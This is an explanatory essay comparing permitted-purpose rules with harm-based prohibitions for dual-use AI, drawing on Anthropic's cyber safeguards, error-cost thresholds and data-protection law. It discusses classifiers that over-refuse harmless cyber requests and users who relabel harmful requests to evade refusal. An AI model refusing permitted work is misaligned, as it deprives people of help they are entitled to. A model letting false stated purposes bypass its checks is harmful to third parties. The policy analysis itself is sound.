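# Listing permitted purposes or prohibiting harms: two ways to govern dual-use AI

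## What is the difference between permitting purposes and prohibiting harms?

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence for which the same system, knowledge or output can serve either legitimate or harmful ends. A government or developer can restrict it by listing the purposes it permits and refusing everything else, or by listing the harms it prohibits and allowing everything else. Regulators have used both approaches for older technologies. They approve medicines for named conditions, but let people use kitchen knives for almost anything except hurting someone. Legislators and AI companies now face the same choice for systems that write software, answer biology questions and look for security flaws.

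### Dual use

In export control agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has some forty member countries, "dual-use" describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Other rules use the term more broadly. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from a European think tank, cites a US regulation on pathogen research that counts work as dual-use if it might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The briefing found no international agreement on whether advanced AI is dual-use. The 2023 US executive order on AI applied the term to general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act does not use it for models. The broader sense suits AI better because some harmful uses, such as extorting money from a hospital, are civilian rather than military.

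Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare general-purpose AI with a knife. A kitchen knife can dice a tomato, open a parcel or fend off an intruder. Whether it does harm depends on how it is used, which can't be determined by examining the knife. The same can be true of an AI system's output. The same list of security flaws in a hospital's server can help the hospital's administrator fix them or an extortionist exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) similarly says that progress in cyber capability can strengthen defence and bring new risks at once.

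Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four categories. The most dangerous includes ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders, and the safest includes debugging and installing patches. Between them lies work whose benefits to attackers and defenders are more evenly balanced, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. Because these professionals imitate criminals, their requests look like criminals' requests. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request rarely settles either point, since at most it contains the requester's own claim.

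### How AI developers restrict use

A model is a trained program that produces text, code or images. Its developer is the company that builds it and usually gives people access through accounts. Account holders agree to a usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit some uses of the model or permit only certain uses. Classifiers are separate automated filters that sort requests or outputs by apparent risk and can block them.

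Developers combine these tools with several others. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company also trains its models to decline some requests, adds hidden instructions mid-conversation to steer an answer, and warns or removes account holders. Its monitoring software condenses many interactions into summaries, so staff can spot activity that looks harmful only in aggregate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar combination of model training, isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring. A classifier that screens a single request has little evidence beyond the request's text, whereas an investigator can compare an account's behaviour over time.

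A developer also has options between answering and refusing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build products on its models, explains how to automatically send a declined request to another model, which for some kinds of risk is a less capable one.

### The two kinds of rule

A *permitted-purpose rule* allows only the uses it lists. A *harm-based prohibition* allows every use except the harmful ones it lists. The *default* is how a rule treats uses it doesn't list.

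Lawyers have an old maxim for each approach. The English judge John Laws applied one to private citizens, who may do anything the law does not forbid, and the other to public bodies, which may do only what the law allows.

Anthropic uses both kinds of rule. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, mainly prohibits harms. It has a long list of forbidden uses, under headings such as weapons, fraud and surveillance, but doesn't ban any industry outright. The company also runs a verified access programme that loosens safeguards for vetted users doing approved work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the kinds of work that each level of access covers, so the programme is much closer to a permitted-purpose rule.

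### Three choices inside every rule

A rule-maker can settle three questions separately: what the decision depends on, what the default is, and who has to prove what. A list of permitted purposes is therefore not necessarily stricter than a list of prohibited harms.

A decision can depend on the requester's purpose, the eventual outcome, the content of the output, or the person asking. Knife laws show these differences. In Coglianese and Crum's examples, airport rules depend on the object itself, regardless of a chef's innocent plans for it. Licensing for surgeons depends on the person, and criminal and civil liability depend largely on what somebody did with the knife. AI rules vary in the same way. A ban on creating ransomware is based on content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so that rule depends on purpose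 even though it is a prohibition.

The default in a contract may differ from the default in the software that enforces it. Anthropic's usage policy does not restrict uses it doesn't list. The classifiers on Fable 5, however, have what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", meaning they block some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. A cybersecurity request must look very clearly safe to get through. By October 2026, Anthropic was describing its generally available models as blocking most cyber work. A customer can therefore comply with the contract and still be refused, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

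A developer must also decide how much proof to require under either approach. One that permits people to test their own systems could accept a user's word, require an attestation (a signed statement that certain facts are true) or insist on documents. The standard for enforcing a prohibition can be low. Anthropic reserves the right to limit or suspend an account if it suspects a violation, so a user may lose access without proof of wrongdoing, even if the rules allow whatever they don't prohibit.

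The table compares four of these rules.

| Rule | What the decision turns on | Default | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport ban on knives in the cabin | The object | Other objects may board, unless another rule bars them | Staff need only find a knife |
| Anthropic's contract ban on unauthorised searches for flaws | The system owner's authorisation | Unlisted uses may go ahead | Anthropic can act on suspicion |
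| Anthropic's cyber classifiers on Fable 5 | Mainly the content of the exchange | Doubtful cyber requests fail | The request must look clearly safe |
| Anthropic's verified access programme | The person and the kind of work | The ordinary safeguards stay in place | The applicant must supply evidence |

Rule-makers can also put one kind of rule inside the other. The cybersecurity section of Anthropic's usage policy is a ban with listed exceptions. It forbids finding or exploiting flaws without the owner's authorisation, but exempts lawful research on systems that users own or operate, work the owner has approved, and bug bounty programmes, in which an organisation invites outsiders to report flaws. Anything that fits none of these exceptions, such as probing an abandoned server with no traceable owner, is forbidden by default. The verified access programme has the reverse structure, a permission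 with listed exclusions. Approved users may do the work their level covers, but nobody at any level may carry out extortion or denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

### One request under both rules

Suppose a programmer asks a model to look for exploitable flaws in a server and says they own it, but nothing in the conversation confirms this.

A permitted-purpose rule might include "testing the security of systems that the requester owns or has permission to test" in its list. The AI developer then has to decide whether the request fits that description and whether the claim of ownership is true. If the developer cannot tell, it refuses or asks for evidence, so the programmer has to prove ownership or go without help. The developer might, for example, ask the programmer to place a particular code on the server, which an outsider could not easily do.

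Under a harm-based prohibition on searching for flaws without the owner's authorisation, the AI developer needs some reason to believe that the server belongs to somebody else, such as an address registered to a bank, to justify a refusal. Without such a reason, the model does the work, and the developer may record the exchange in case a suspicious pattern appears later. If the server does belong to somebody else, that owner bears the risk of the developer's uncertainty.

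The two rules give different answers only when the developer is unsure who owns the server. Developers are usually unsure, because they have only what users type to go on.

An ownership test is not enough on its own. The programmer's server probably runs the same software as many other people's, so a flaw in one copy is likely to be a flaw in all of them, and a criminal could pass the test by renting a server. This is a good reason to add a test of content, as Anthropic's classifiers do. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and from automatically generating exploits, the working code that takes advantage of a flaw. It treats flaws that existing tools can detect as low-risk and expects many requests about them to succeed, though it still blocks a large fraction. The programmer might therefore learn about a well-known weakness in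 the server but be refused help with a subtle one, whether or not the programmer owns the server.

The rules also differ in how they handle uses that their writers did not foresee. If the programmer wants the list of flaws for a lawsuit, to show that a former business partner could have broken in, a permitted-purpose rule that mentions only repair and routine testing does not cover the request. The AI developer must refuse it, although it is harmless, until somebody amends the rule. A prohibition that mentions only unauthorised searches does not apply if the programmer examines hundreds of rented servers with the owners' consent and sells the resulting catalogue of flaws to criminals. The model keeps helping until somebody amends the prohibition.

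Better drafting will reduce such gaps but not close them. Coglianese and Crum argue that nobody can specify in advance every use of a foundation model, a broadly trained model that people can apply to many tasks. Any list of approved uses or of harms will therefore be incomplete. Omissions lead to wrongful refusals if unlisted uses are forbidden by default, and to missed abuses if they are allowed.

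### Deny by default

Computer security has long answered this problem by having systems decide access by permission rather than by exclusion. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes this among its eight design principles as "fail-safe defaults" and credits the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Engineers now usually call it "deny by default".

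Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants access than in one that excludes people. If a designer makes an error in granting access, it will probably lock out a legitimate user, who soon complains. An error in excluding people tends to let the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed because normal use continues. They also pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so to prove that a system meets it, the designer would have to show that every possible threat had been anticipated.

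Part of this reasoning carries over to AI. Developers do learn of wrongful refusals. According to Anthropic, when its classifiers decline a request before any output, it charges for the request only in categories where it measures few false alarms. As of September 2026, cybersecurity was not one of those categories.

The list itself is harder to carry over. In a conventional computer system, the list pairs users with files, and a password lets the machine check who is asking. A purpose has no equivalent of a password, because it concerns what somebody will do after receiving the information. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control after release as a separate and more demanding goal. Their example was a tax adviser who receives a client's income details and must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few systems attempted such control in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete.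 The paper's glossary does include one device that addresses the reason for a request. A "prescript" is a rule that a person must follow before gaining access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

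## Which default makes the less costly mistakes?

Wrongful refusals and missed abuses rarely do equal harm. Lawyers and economists compare such mistakes by multiplying how often each occurs by how much harm it does. In 1984, Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* brought this method into American competition law, where the two mistakes are condemning a harmless business practice and acquitting a harmful one.

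The comparison needs three quantities. Let q be the probability that an unlisted use is harmful, H the harm that the AI's help adds if it is, and B the benefit if it is not. Refusing loses the benefit whenever the use is harmless, so it costs (1 − q)B on average. Allowing costs qH on average. Refusal is therefore the cheaper mistake when

qH > (1 − q)B, or equivalently q/(1 − q) > B/H.

Solving for q gives a threshold of B/(B + H). If the harm is nine times the benefit, for example, a developer should refuse once the chance of harm exceeds one in ten. H includes only the harm that the model's help adds, so it is small if an attacker could get the same answer from a search engine, even when the attack is terrible.

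Medicine uses the same formula. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who calculated how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Refusing a request is like giving the treatment: it helps if the suspicion is right and does damage if it is wrong. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, because it is so toxic.

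### Two worked examples

The dollar figures below are invented. One request, to check a website's login page for well-known weaknesses, is common and fairly harmless. The other, to design an experiment that would make a dangerous virus spread more easily, is rare and potentially catastrophic, though a vaccine researcher might have legitimate reasons to make it. The $10 billion harm could represent a 1% chance that the help leads to a $1 trillion epidemic.

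| | Login-page check | Virus experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if harmless (B) | $50 | $100,000 |
| Harm if harmful (H) | $500 | $10 billion |
| Threshold, B/(B + H) | 9.1% | About 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |
| Assumed probability of harm (q) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average loss from refusing | $49.50 | $99,900 |
| Average loss from allowing | $5 | $10 million |

The virus request is one-tenth as likely to be harmful as the login-page check, yet allowing it does about a hundred times as much harm as refusing it. The login-page check would have to be nine times riskier before refusing it made sense.

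*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives similar advice. It suggests that a model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Under this advice, a model should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others, but may do other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. In the formula, a threshold of one in a million means that the harm is about a million times the benefit, while a threshold above one half means that the harm is smaller than the benefit.

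The number of requests does not affect the threshold, because it multiplies both losses equally. But the size of the loss determines whether a third option, checking the requester, is worthwhile. A $10,000 background check would cost far too much for a login page. For the virus experiment, it would be well worth the price if it reliably separated vaccine researchers from everyone else, because refusing every request loses $99,900 per request.

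Developers have to estimate these quantities. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each kind of request on five properties. Two concern potential harm, one is technical difficulty, and two concern defensive value, including how often legitimate users would make the request. Each organisation would set its own cut-off for refusal, based on its tolerance for risk.

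Debates in competition law show how much the choice of default depends on estimates of error costs. Easterbrook thought wrongly condemning a company was worse than wrongly clearing one, because markets tend to erode monopolies while bad court rulings last. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, disputes that rulings outlast market power and argues that mistaken assumptions like this one biased a neutral method against intervention. Lambert still favours minimising the combined cost of errors and decisions, but also doubts that wrongly condemning companies is systematically worse. An AI developer can bias the calculation just as easily by assuming that refused users will find help elsewhere or that attackers would have succeeded anyway.

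### The requests that neither list covers

q also depends on which list the rule-maker has already written. Suppose 1,000 people ask for something like the login-page check. Of these requests, 900 are recognisably legitimate, 10 are recognisably harmful, and 90 are unclear. Five of the unclear requests are harmful.

A permitted-purpose rule that lists the recognisably legitimate uses leaves 100 requests unlisted, of which 15 are harmful. That share is above the 9.1% threshold, so refusing them looks right. A harm-based prohibition that lists the recognisable harms leaves 990 requests unlisted, of which 5 are harmful. That is about 0.5%, so allowing them looks right too. Each default looks right because the requests it covers include easy cases that either rule would decide correctly.

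The two rules disagree only about the 90 unclear requests, of which 5 would cause harm, so q is 5.6%. Allowing all 90 would cause $2,500 in harm, while refusing them would lose $4,250 in benefits, so the rule that prohibits harms is better here. A developer comparing defaults should estimate q only for the requests on which the rules disagree.

### Irreversible harm

The simple formula treats each decision as final and isolated. In practice, a developer learns from experience and can change its decisions, though it can't take back instructions that somebody has already copied. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises the classic work on this problem, in which Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action is irreversible and its results are uncertain, there is value in keeping the ability to act differently once more is known. They called this "quasi-option value", and an ordinary comparison of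 expected losses leaves it out.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that switch will be unable to switch back. Even a risk-neutral planner does best by adopting the technology gradually. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident and lets more sectors switch. If potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress can justify slower adoption. A regulator that cannot tailor taxes to each sector can still do some good by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

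This result depends on the assumption that time alone reveals danger. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting. In this two-period model, AI brings a benefit b in each period but, with probability μ, also does damage d. Full use in the first period reveals whether it does.

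Suppose the benefit b is 1, the damage d is 10, and the second period has a weight δ of 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of damage, μ, is below b/d, or 10%. If adoption is reversible, full use yields b − μd in the first period. In the second, it yields b if AI proved harmless and nothing if it proved harmful, because everyone stops using it. The total, b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 17.4%. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in that denominator, but its own payoff expression gives a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only if μ is at most b/((1 + δ)d − δb), or 5.5%. Reversibility therefore roughly triples the highest probability of damage at which full adoption is justified.

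In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They find that a regulator gets the best worst-case protection by capping how quickly a company can scale up a technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Under the model's assumptions, the cap works regardless of what the company privately knows.

Similarly, a developer could allow a small number of unlisted uses under close observation and raise the limit if nothing goes wrong. This would work for harms that grow with volume, such as spam or automated fraud, but not for the virus experiment, where a single answer may be enough to cause harm.

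### Unforeseen benefits and harms

The strongest recent case for allowing unlisted uses, Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run a society is scattered among individuals and never exists in one place. Much of it is unspoken, and people often don't know what they want until they have to choose. Dickinson's example is home insurance, where nobody, including the buyer, can say how much cover is right for a particular house until the buyer has to decide. A committee listing the worthwhile uses of AI would face the same difficulty and would probably underestimate the value of whatever it left out.

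Underestimating the benefit matters much more for everyday requests than for catastrophic ones. If the true benefit is ten times the estimate, the threshold for the login-page check rises from 9.1% to 50%. The threshold for the virus experiment rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is still far below the assumed risk of 1 in 1,000.

Ignorance also affects the approach of prohibiting harms. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that preventive rules are not enough under such uncertainty, and that lawmakers should pay more attention to compensation and responsibility after harm occurs. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that missed abuses are harder to notice than wrongful refusals. Criminals also have a reason to keep their abuses secret.

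### Slow amendments and users who adapt

A gap in a list does damage until somebody notices and fixes it. If adding a permitted purpose takes R months, and discovering and banning a new abuse takes A months, refusal is cheaper when

q/(1 − q) > (B/H) × (R/A).

Government lists can be slow to change. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a US agency would probably have to publish new criteria for restricting AI models and invite public comment before adopting them, and predicts that AI techniques will advance faster than this process. If approving a new purpose takes a year and banning a new abuse takes a month, the threshold for the login-page check rises from 9.1% to about 55%. If a developer can add a purpose in a month but takes a year to discover a hidden abuse, the threshold falls to 0.8%, and refusal becomes the better default even though only 1% of requests are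 harmful.

Amending the list also costs money. If adding a purpose takes $10,000 of staff time and each legitimate use is worth $50, the addition covers its cost only if it allows at least 200 uses. Unusual but harmless purposes may therefore never reach the list.

Users also respond to the lists. In the example of 1,000 requests, the ten recognisable wrongdoers might reword their requests to look merely unclear. There would then be 100 unclear requests, 15 of them harmful, and refusing them all would do less damage than answering them. But if the developer starts refusing unclear requests, the wrongdoers can claim one of the permitted purposes instead.

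When a fraction m of harmful users get through by relabelling their requests, refusal prevents only (1 − m)qH of harm, while honest users who don't relabel still lose their benefits. If 90% of harmful users get through, the login-page threshold rises to 50%. The virus threshold rises only to 1 in 10,000, so refusal is still worthwhile there even though it stops only one harmful user in ten. If all harmful users get through, refusal prevents no harm in either case. The value of a permitted-purpose rule therefore depends on how hard it is to claim a purpose falsely.

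### Detailed rules and general standards

Some lists need amending less often because their wording is broad. A ban on "helping people cause serious harm" would cover many abuses that nobody has thought of yet, but somebody would have to decide what it means in each case. Legal scholars distinguish detailed rules, whose content is fixed before people act, from standards, whose content becomes clear only when somebody applies them. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) contrasts a ban on driving above 25 miles per hour with a ban on driving at excessively high speeds in bad weather.

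How detailed to make a rule is a separate choice from which default to use. A permission can be detailed ("testing servers with the owner's written consent") or general ("legitimate security research"), and so can a prohibition.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of writing and applying two kinds of law. Detailed rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply, because people must interpret them before acting and judges must interpret them again afterwards. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how often the law will be used. For example, if a detailed rule costs $100,000 to write and $1 per application, while a standard costs $10,000 to write and $10 per application, the rule saves $9 each time and recovers its extra $90,000 after 10,000 applications.

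*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) concludes from this reasoning that rules make sense as AI spreads through ordinary life. But the uses change, so what matters is how many times people apply a rule before it becomes obsolete. At 4,000 applications a month, a rule that lasts a year gets 48,000 applications, easily enough to justify the work of writing it, while a rule that lasts two months gets only 8,000, which is too few.

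AI may also reduce the cost of applying standards. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) argues that AI reverses the usual comparison, because a model that has learned a standard can apply it without waiting for a court to settle its meaning. If each judgement cost $2 instead of $10, the detailed rule would have to be applied 90,000 times to pay for itself. The legal scholars Casey and Niblett go further, suggesting that the distinction between rules and standards will disappear once algorithms can take every circumstance into account. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* expresses doubt about this prediction and concern about letting algorithms decide guilt.

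A judgement that takes little effort to make can still be wrong or hard to predict. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out how it applies to them. This is difficult when the answer depends on a model's judgement of each conversation. Later economists added that the people subject to a law often know things its enforcers don't, and that a standard gives them more room to exploit this than a rule does. For example, someone who knows that a model considers stated reasons will make sure to state a good one.

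Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules for Claude, except where mistakes would be severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. The virus experiment fits this exception well, unlike the login-page check. Catastrophic outputs probably also change more slowly than ordinary uses, so a detailed rule about them should last longer.

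The speed of change also affects who should write the details. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) examines how specific the requirements for the most advanced AI should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. When uses change every month, the details belong in a document that somebody can revise monthly rather than in a statute.

### Liberty and precaution

Someone could accept all of these calculations and still object to having to explain themselves. On the liberty view, people don't need a reason to do something harmless, and anyone who wants to stop them has to justify it. A permitted-purpose rule makes the user give a reason instead. A woman who wants to find hidden tracking software on her phone might have to tell an AI company about her marriage first. Most people who ask such questions have done nothing wrong, yet they give up their privacy because of what a few others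 might do. The law can instead punish the few who cause harm. Askell and colleagues express part of this concern when they write that assuming malicious intent would insult people with legitimate reasons for asking.

Dickinson adds that general laws already cover many new abuses. Fraud law applies to a deceptive website as well as a dishonest salesman, because it depends on the deception rather than the technology. Special laws for new technologies tend to become outdated and to favour politically influential groups.

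Some writers extend the argument from users to developers. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes Hoffman and Beato's case for "permissionless innovation", in which companies release AI products without prior approval and improve them based on customer feedback. The paper rejects this as naive, citing social media. Customer feedback is also a poor guide to harms to people who aren't customers.

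Punishment after the fact works best if investigators can trace the harm and the offender can pay for it. Neither is likely after an epidemic, and payment could not undo the deaths. The liberty argument is also weaker against a company's restrictions than against a government's. A locksmith who turns away a suspicious customer does not take away that customer's freedom, though the comparison is less convincing if only a few locksmiths can open the door.

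Advocates of precaution reply that the people who bear the risk may not have agreed to it or share in the benefits, and can't easily assess it. The developer knows more and earns money from the technology, so they argue that it should produce the evidence. *Regulating AI* (2026), which examines policy reports from US states, describes the precautionary principle as shifting the burden of proof to those who promote a technology. It finds that the reports largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption, and that industry had disproportionate influence on the committees behind them. Dickinson sees the opposite bias, in which frightened voters push politicians into overreacting.

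Precaution is much less useful if it treats refusal as risk-free. If an AI won't help a hospital administrator find a security flaw, the hospital is still exposed to anyone who finds it first. Askell and colleagues therefore tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. The argument for precaution is most persuasive for harms that are both enormous and irreversible, which are also the harms that punishment afterward does least to address.

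Many cybersecurity requests fall between these extremes. If finding a serious flaw is worth $10,000 to a defender but would let an attacker do $1 million of mostly recoverable damage, the threshold is about a 1% probability of misuse. A developer should then allow the request if it estimates that probability at 0.5% and refuse if it estimates 2%. Few developers can make such a precise estimate from the text of a request, so better evidence about the requester may help more than changing the default.

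## How does data protection law hold data to a stated purpose?

European data protection law gets better evidence about why people use personal information by making them state a purpose in advance and holding them to it. A clinic that records patients' voices to study depression must settle on that purpose before it records anyone, tell the patients, and keep to it. If the clinic later sells the recordings to an insurer, a regulator can compare the sale with the stated purpose without having to prove that the sale hurt anybody.

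Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out a principle that lawyers call purpose limitation. Controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, must collect it for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

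Purpose limitation is older than the GDPR. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, find a version of it in the Fair Information Practice Principles, which a US government committee published in 1973. In 1983, according to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Principles Relating to Processing*, Germany's constitutional court objected to the state processing personal data "in reserve", for uses it had not yet decided on.

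### Stating the purpose

A purpose is specified if it is precise enough to tell which uses it covers. In 2013, Europe's data protection authorities said that purposes such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague. A purpose is explicit if the controller expresses it clearly enough for the people concerned and the regulator to understand it the same way. It is legitimate if it complies with the law in general, including employment and consumer law.

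The controller also needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. The most flexible is "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, lists three conditions for relying on it in *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), adopted in November. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. There must be no less intrusive method that would serve it equally well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

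The GDPR contains a closed list of legal grounds, but each controller writes its own list of purposes. A bakery can record its customers' allergies so that it can serve them safely, without waiting for an official to add that purpose to a statute. In this respect the GDPR is a commitment rule. It resembles a permitted-purpose rule in which the regulated organisation chooses the purposes and is then bound by them. Helbing notes that having to specify a purpose makes the controller examine its aims before it collects any data. The GDPR prescribes no form for specifying a purpose, but a controller that keeps no written record will struggle to show that it complied.

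This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of foreseeing every worthwhile use, because each organisation has to foresee only its own. The obvious weakness is that a controller can list many purposes, but each one needs a legal ground, and the controller may collect only the data that the purpose requires. For example, a bakery would have trouble explaining why it needed to assess its customers' creditworthiness.

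### Changing the purpose

Controllers often think of new uses for data after collecting it. Article 6(4) of the GDPR allows a new use if the person the data is about consents or if a law meeting certain conditions authorises it. Otherwise, the controller has to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, considering at least five factors.

Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR* mentions two possible reuses of customer data. A hardware store might want to offer discounts based on what customers have bought, and a city government might want to use a grocery store's customer data to encourage some shoppers to eat healthier food. The table shows how the five factors might apply.

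| Factor | Hardware store's discounts | City's healthy-food campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Close, since both concern sales to the same customers | Weak, since selling groceries has little to do with public health work |
| Context of collection | Customers deal with the store and may expect offers | Shoppers gave the data to a shop, not to officials |
| Nature of the data | Mostly unrevealing | Diet can reveal illness or religion |
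| Possible consequences | Cheaper paint for some customers | Unwanted official attention to what people eat |
| Safeguards | The store can let customers opt out | The city can hide names during analysis, but needs them to contact people |

The store would probably pass and the city probably would not, unless it had consent or a suitable law to rely on. The GDPR does not weight the factors, so careful lawyers could disagree about less obvious cases.

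In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied the compatibility test to Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' details into a test database while dealing with a server fault. The court held that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose, because subscribers depend on a working service. But Digi had kept the copy for well over a year, and the court held that a company may not keep such a copy for longer than the tests and repairs require.

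In Kaplow's terms, the compatibility test is a standard rather than a detailed rule, and the organisation that wants the data is the first to apply it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider the test "rather toothless" for this reason. They call its criteria insubstantial and add that the limit weakens as data passes through several stages of processing, because each new use need only be compatible with the original purpose, not identical to it.

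The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has replaced part of this standard with a list. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 71* (2025) amended the British version of Article 5(1)(b). Guidance from the British regulator, ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, explains that the law now names several reuses that count as compatible, including detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people. This makes it easier to predict whether a reuse is compatible, but Parliament rather than the controller now decides which new purposes are treated that way.

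### Research and statistics

The GDPR treats scientific or historical research, statistics, and archiving in the public interest as compatible with the purpose for which data was first collected. A hospital that collected records to treat patients can later use them to study which treatments worked. Article 89 requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and researchers must use data that identifies nobody if that is enough for the study. The article also allows legislators to relax some individual rights, including the right to object.

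The definition of research therefore matters a great deal, because an organisation whose work qualifies no longer has to defend its new purpose. The GDPR's articles do not define research. Its preamble does limit the privilege for statistics, since the result must be aggregate data and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. An insurer could therefore count how often people with depression make claims, but could not rely on the statistical privilege to raise one customer's premium.

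### Lists written by legislators

Legislators sometimes write the purposes themselves. The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, covers the "secondary use" of health records, meaning their use for purposes other than treating the patient. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* mentions research, policy-making, patient safety and official statistics among the purposes that would benefit society.

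Article 53 lists the permitted purposes:

- protecting public and occupational health
- policy-making and regulation
- official statistics
- teaching in the health and care sectors
- scientific research related to health or care, including training and testing AI systems
- improving care and treatment

Only public bodies and EU institutions may use the data for the first three permitted purposes. Article 54 prohibits anyone from using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, to set the terms of job offers, insurance or loans, or to advertise. It also prohibits using the data to develop harmful products, such as tobacco or weapons, or for activities that conflict with national ethical rules.

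Even though the default is refusal, a list of prohibitions is needed because one project can fit both the permitted and the prohibited lists. An insurer that trains a model to predict depression may be doing health research by any ordinary definition, while planning to use the results to set premiums. Article 54 requires refusal in such cases.

Users must also apply for a permit by describing their project to a national health data access body, which normally decides within three months. TEHDAS2, a joint project of European health agencies, gives non-binding advice on this review in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026). It recommends that the access body verify that Article 53 permits the purpose, screen the application for risks under Article 54, and then choose safeguards in proportion to those risks.

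An approved user can analyze the records only in a secure computing environment, and can download only data that identifies nobody. This avoids some of the difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in controlling information after release, since the most sensitive information never leaves the environment. Patients can opt out of secondary use, with limited exceptions.

These rules are not yet operating. The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025. According to a leaflet from SPMS (2025), an agency of Portugal's health ministry, it begins to apply generally on 26 March 2027, but most of the rules on secondary use start in March 2029. Genetic data, clinical trial data and a few other categories follow in March 2031, and provisions for countries outside the EU in March 2035. As of December 2026, therefore, nobody has tested how well access bodies can judge a purpose from an application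 under the two lists.

The US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people's debts and payment histories. These companies may supply a report only for a purpose that the Act lists, such as lending, underwriting insurance, hiring, or deciding whether somebody qualifies for a government licence or benefit. They may not supply one to a neighbour who is merely curious, even if doing so would cause no harm.

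The Act divides the work of checking between the two sides of the sale:

1. The buyer identifies itself, certifies the purpose and certifies that it will use the report for nothing else.
2. The seller makes a reasonable effort to verify a new buyer's identity and the use it has certified.
3. The seller refuses if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer will use the report for an unlisted purpose.

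The certification has legal force. Someone who knowingly obtains a report under false pretences can go to prison for up to two years. Employers must also get the applicant's written permission, and give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

People can also ask who has obtained their reports, and the reporting company must generally name everyone who did so in the past year, or the past two years for hiring. Anyone who finds an enquiry from a lender they have never dealt with can complain. Purposes such as lending also leave evidence, because a genuine lender will have an application or an existing account. The checks can still fail, as when criminals posing as small businesses bought records from the data broker ChoicePoint.

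| Regime | Who writes the purposes | What happens to an unlisted purpose | Who checks before the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller | It needs to be compatible, or to have consent or a suitable law behind it | Usually the controller |
| European Health Data Space | EU legislators | The access body refuses a permit | A public body |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The US Congress | The seller refuses the report | The seller, starting from the buyer's certification |

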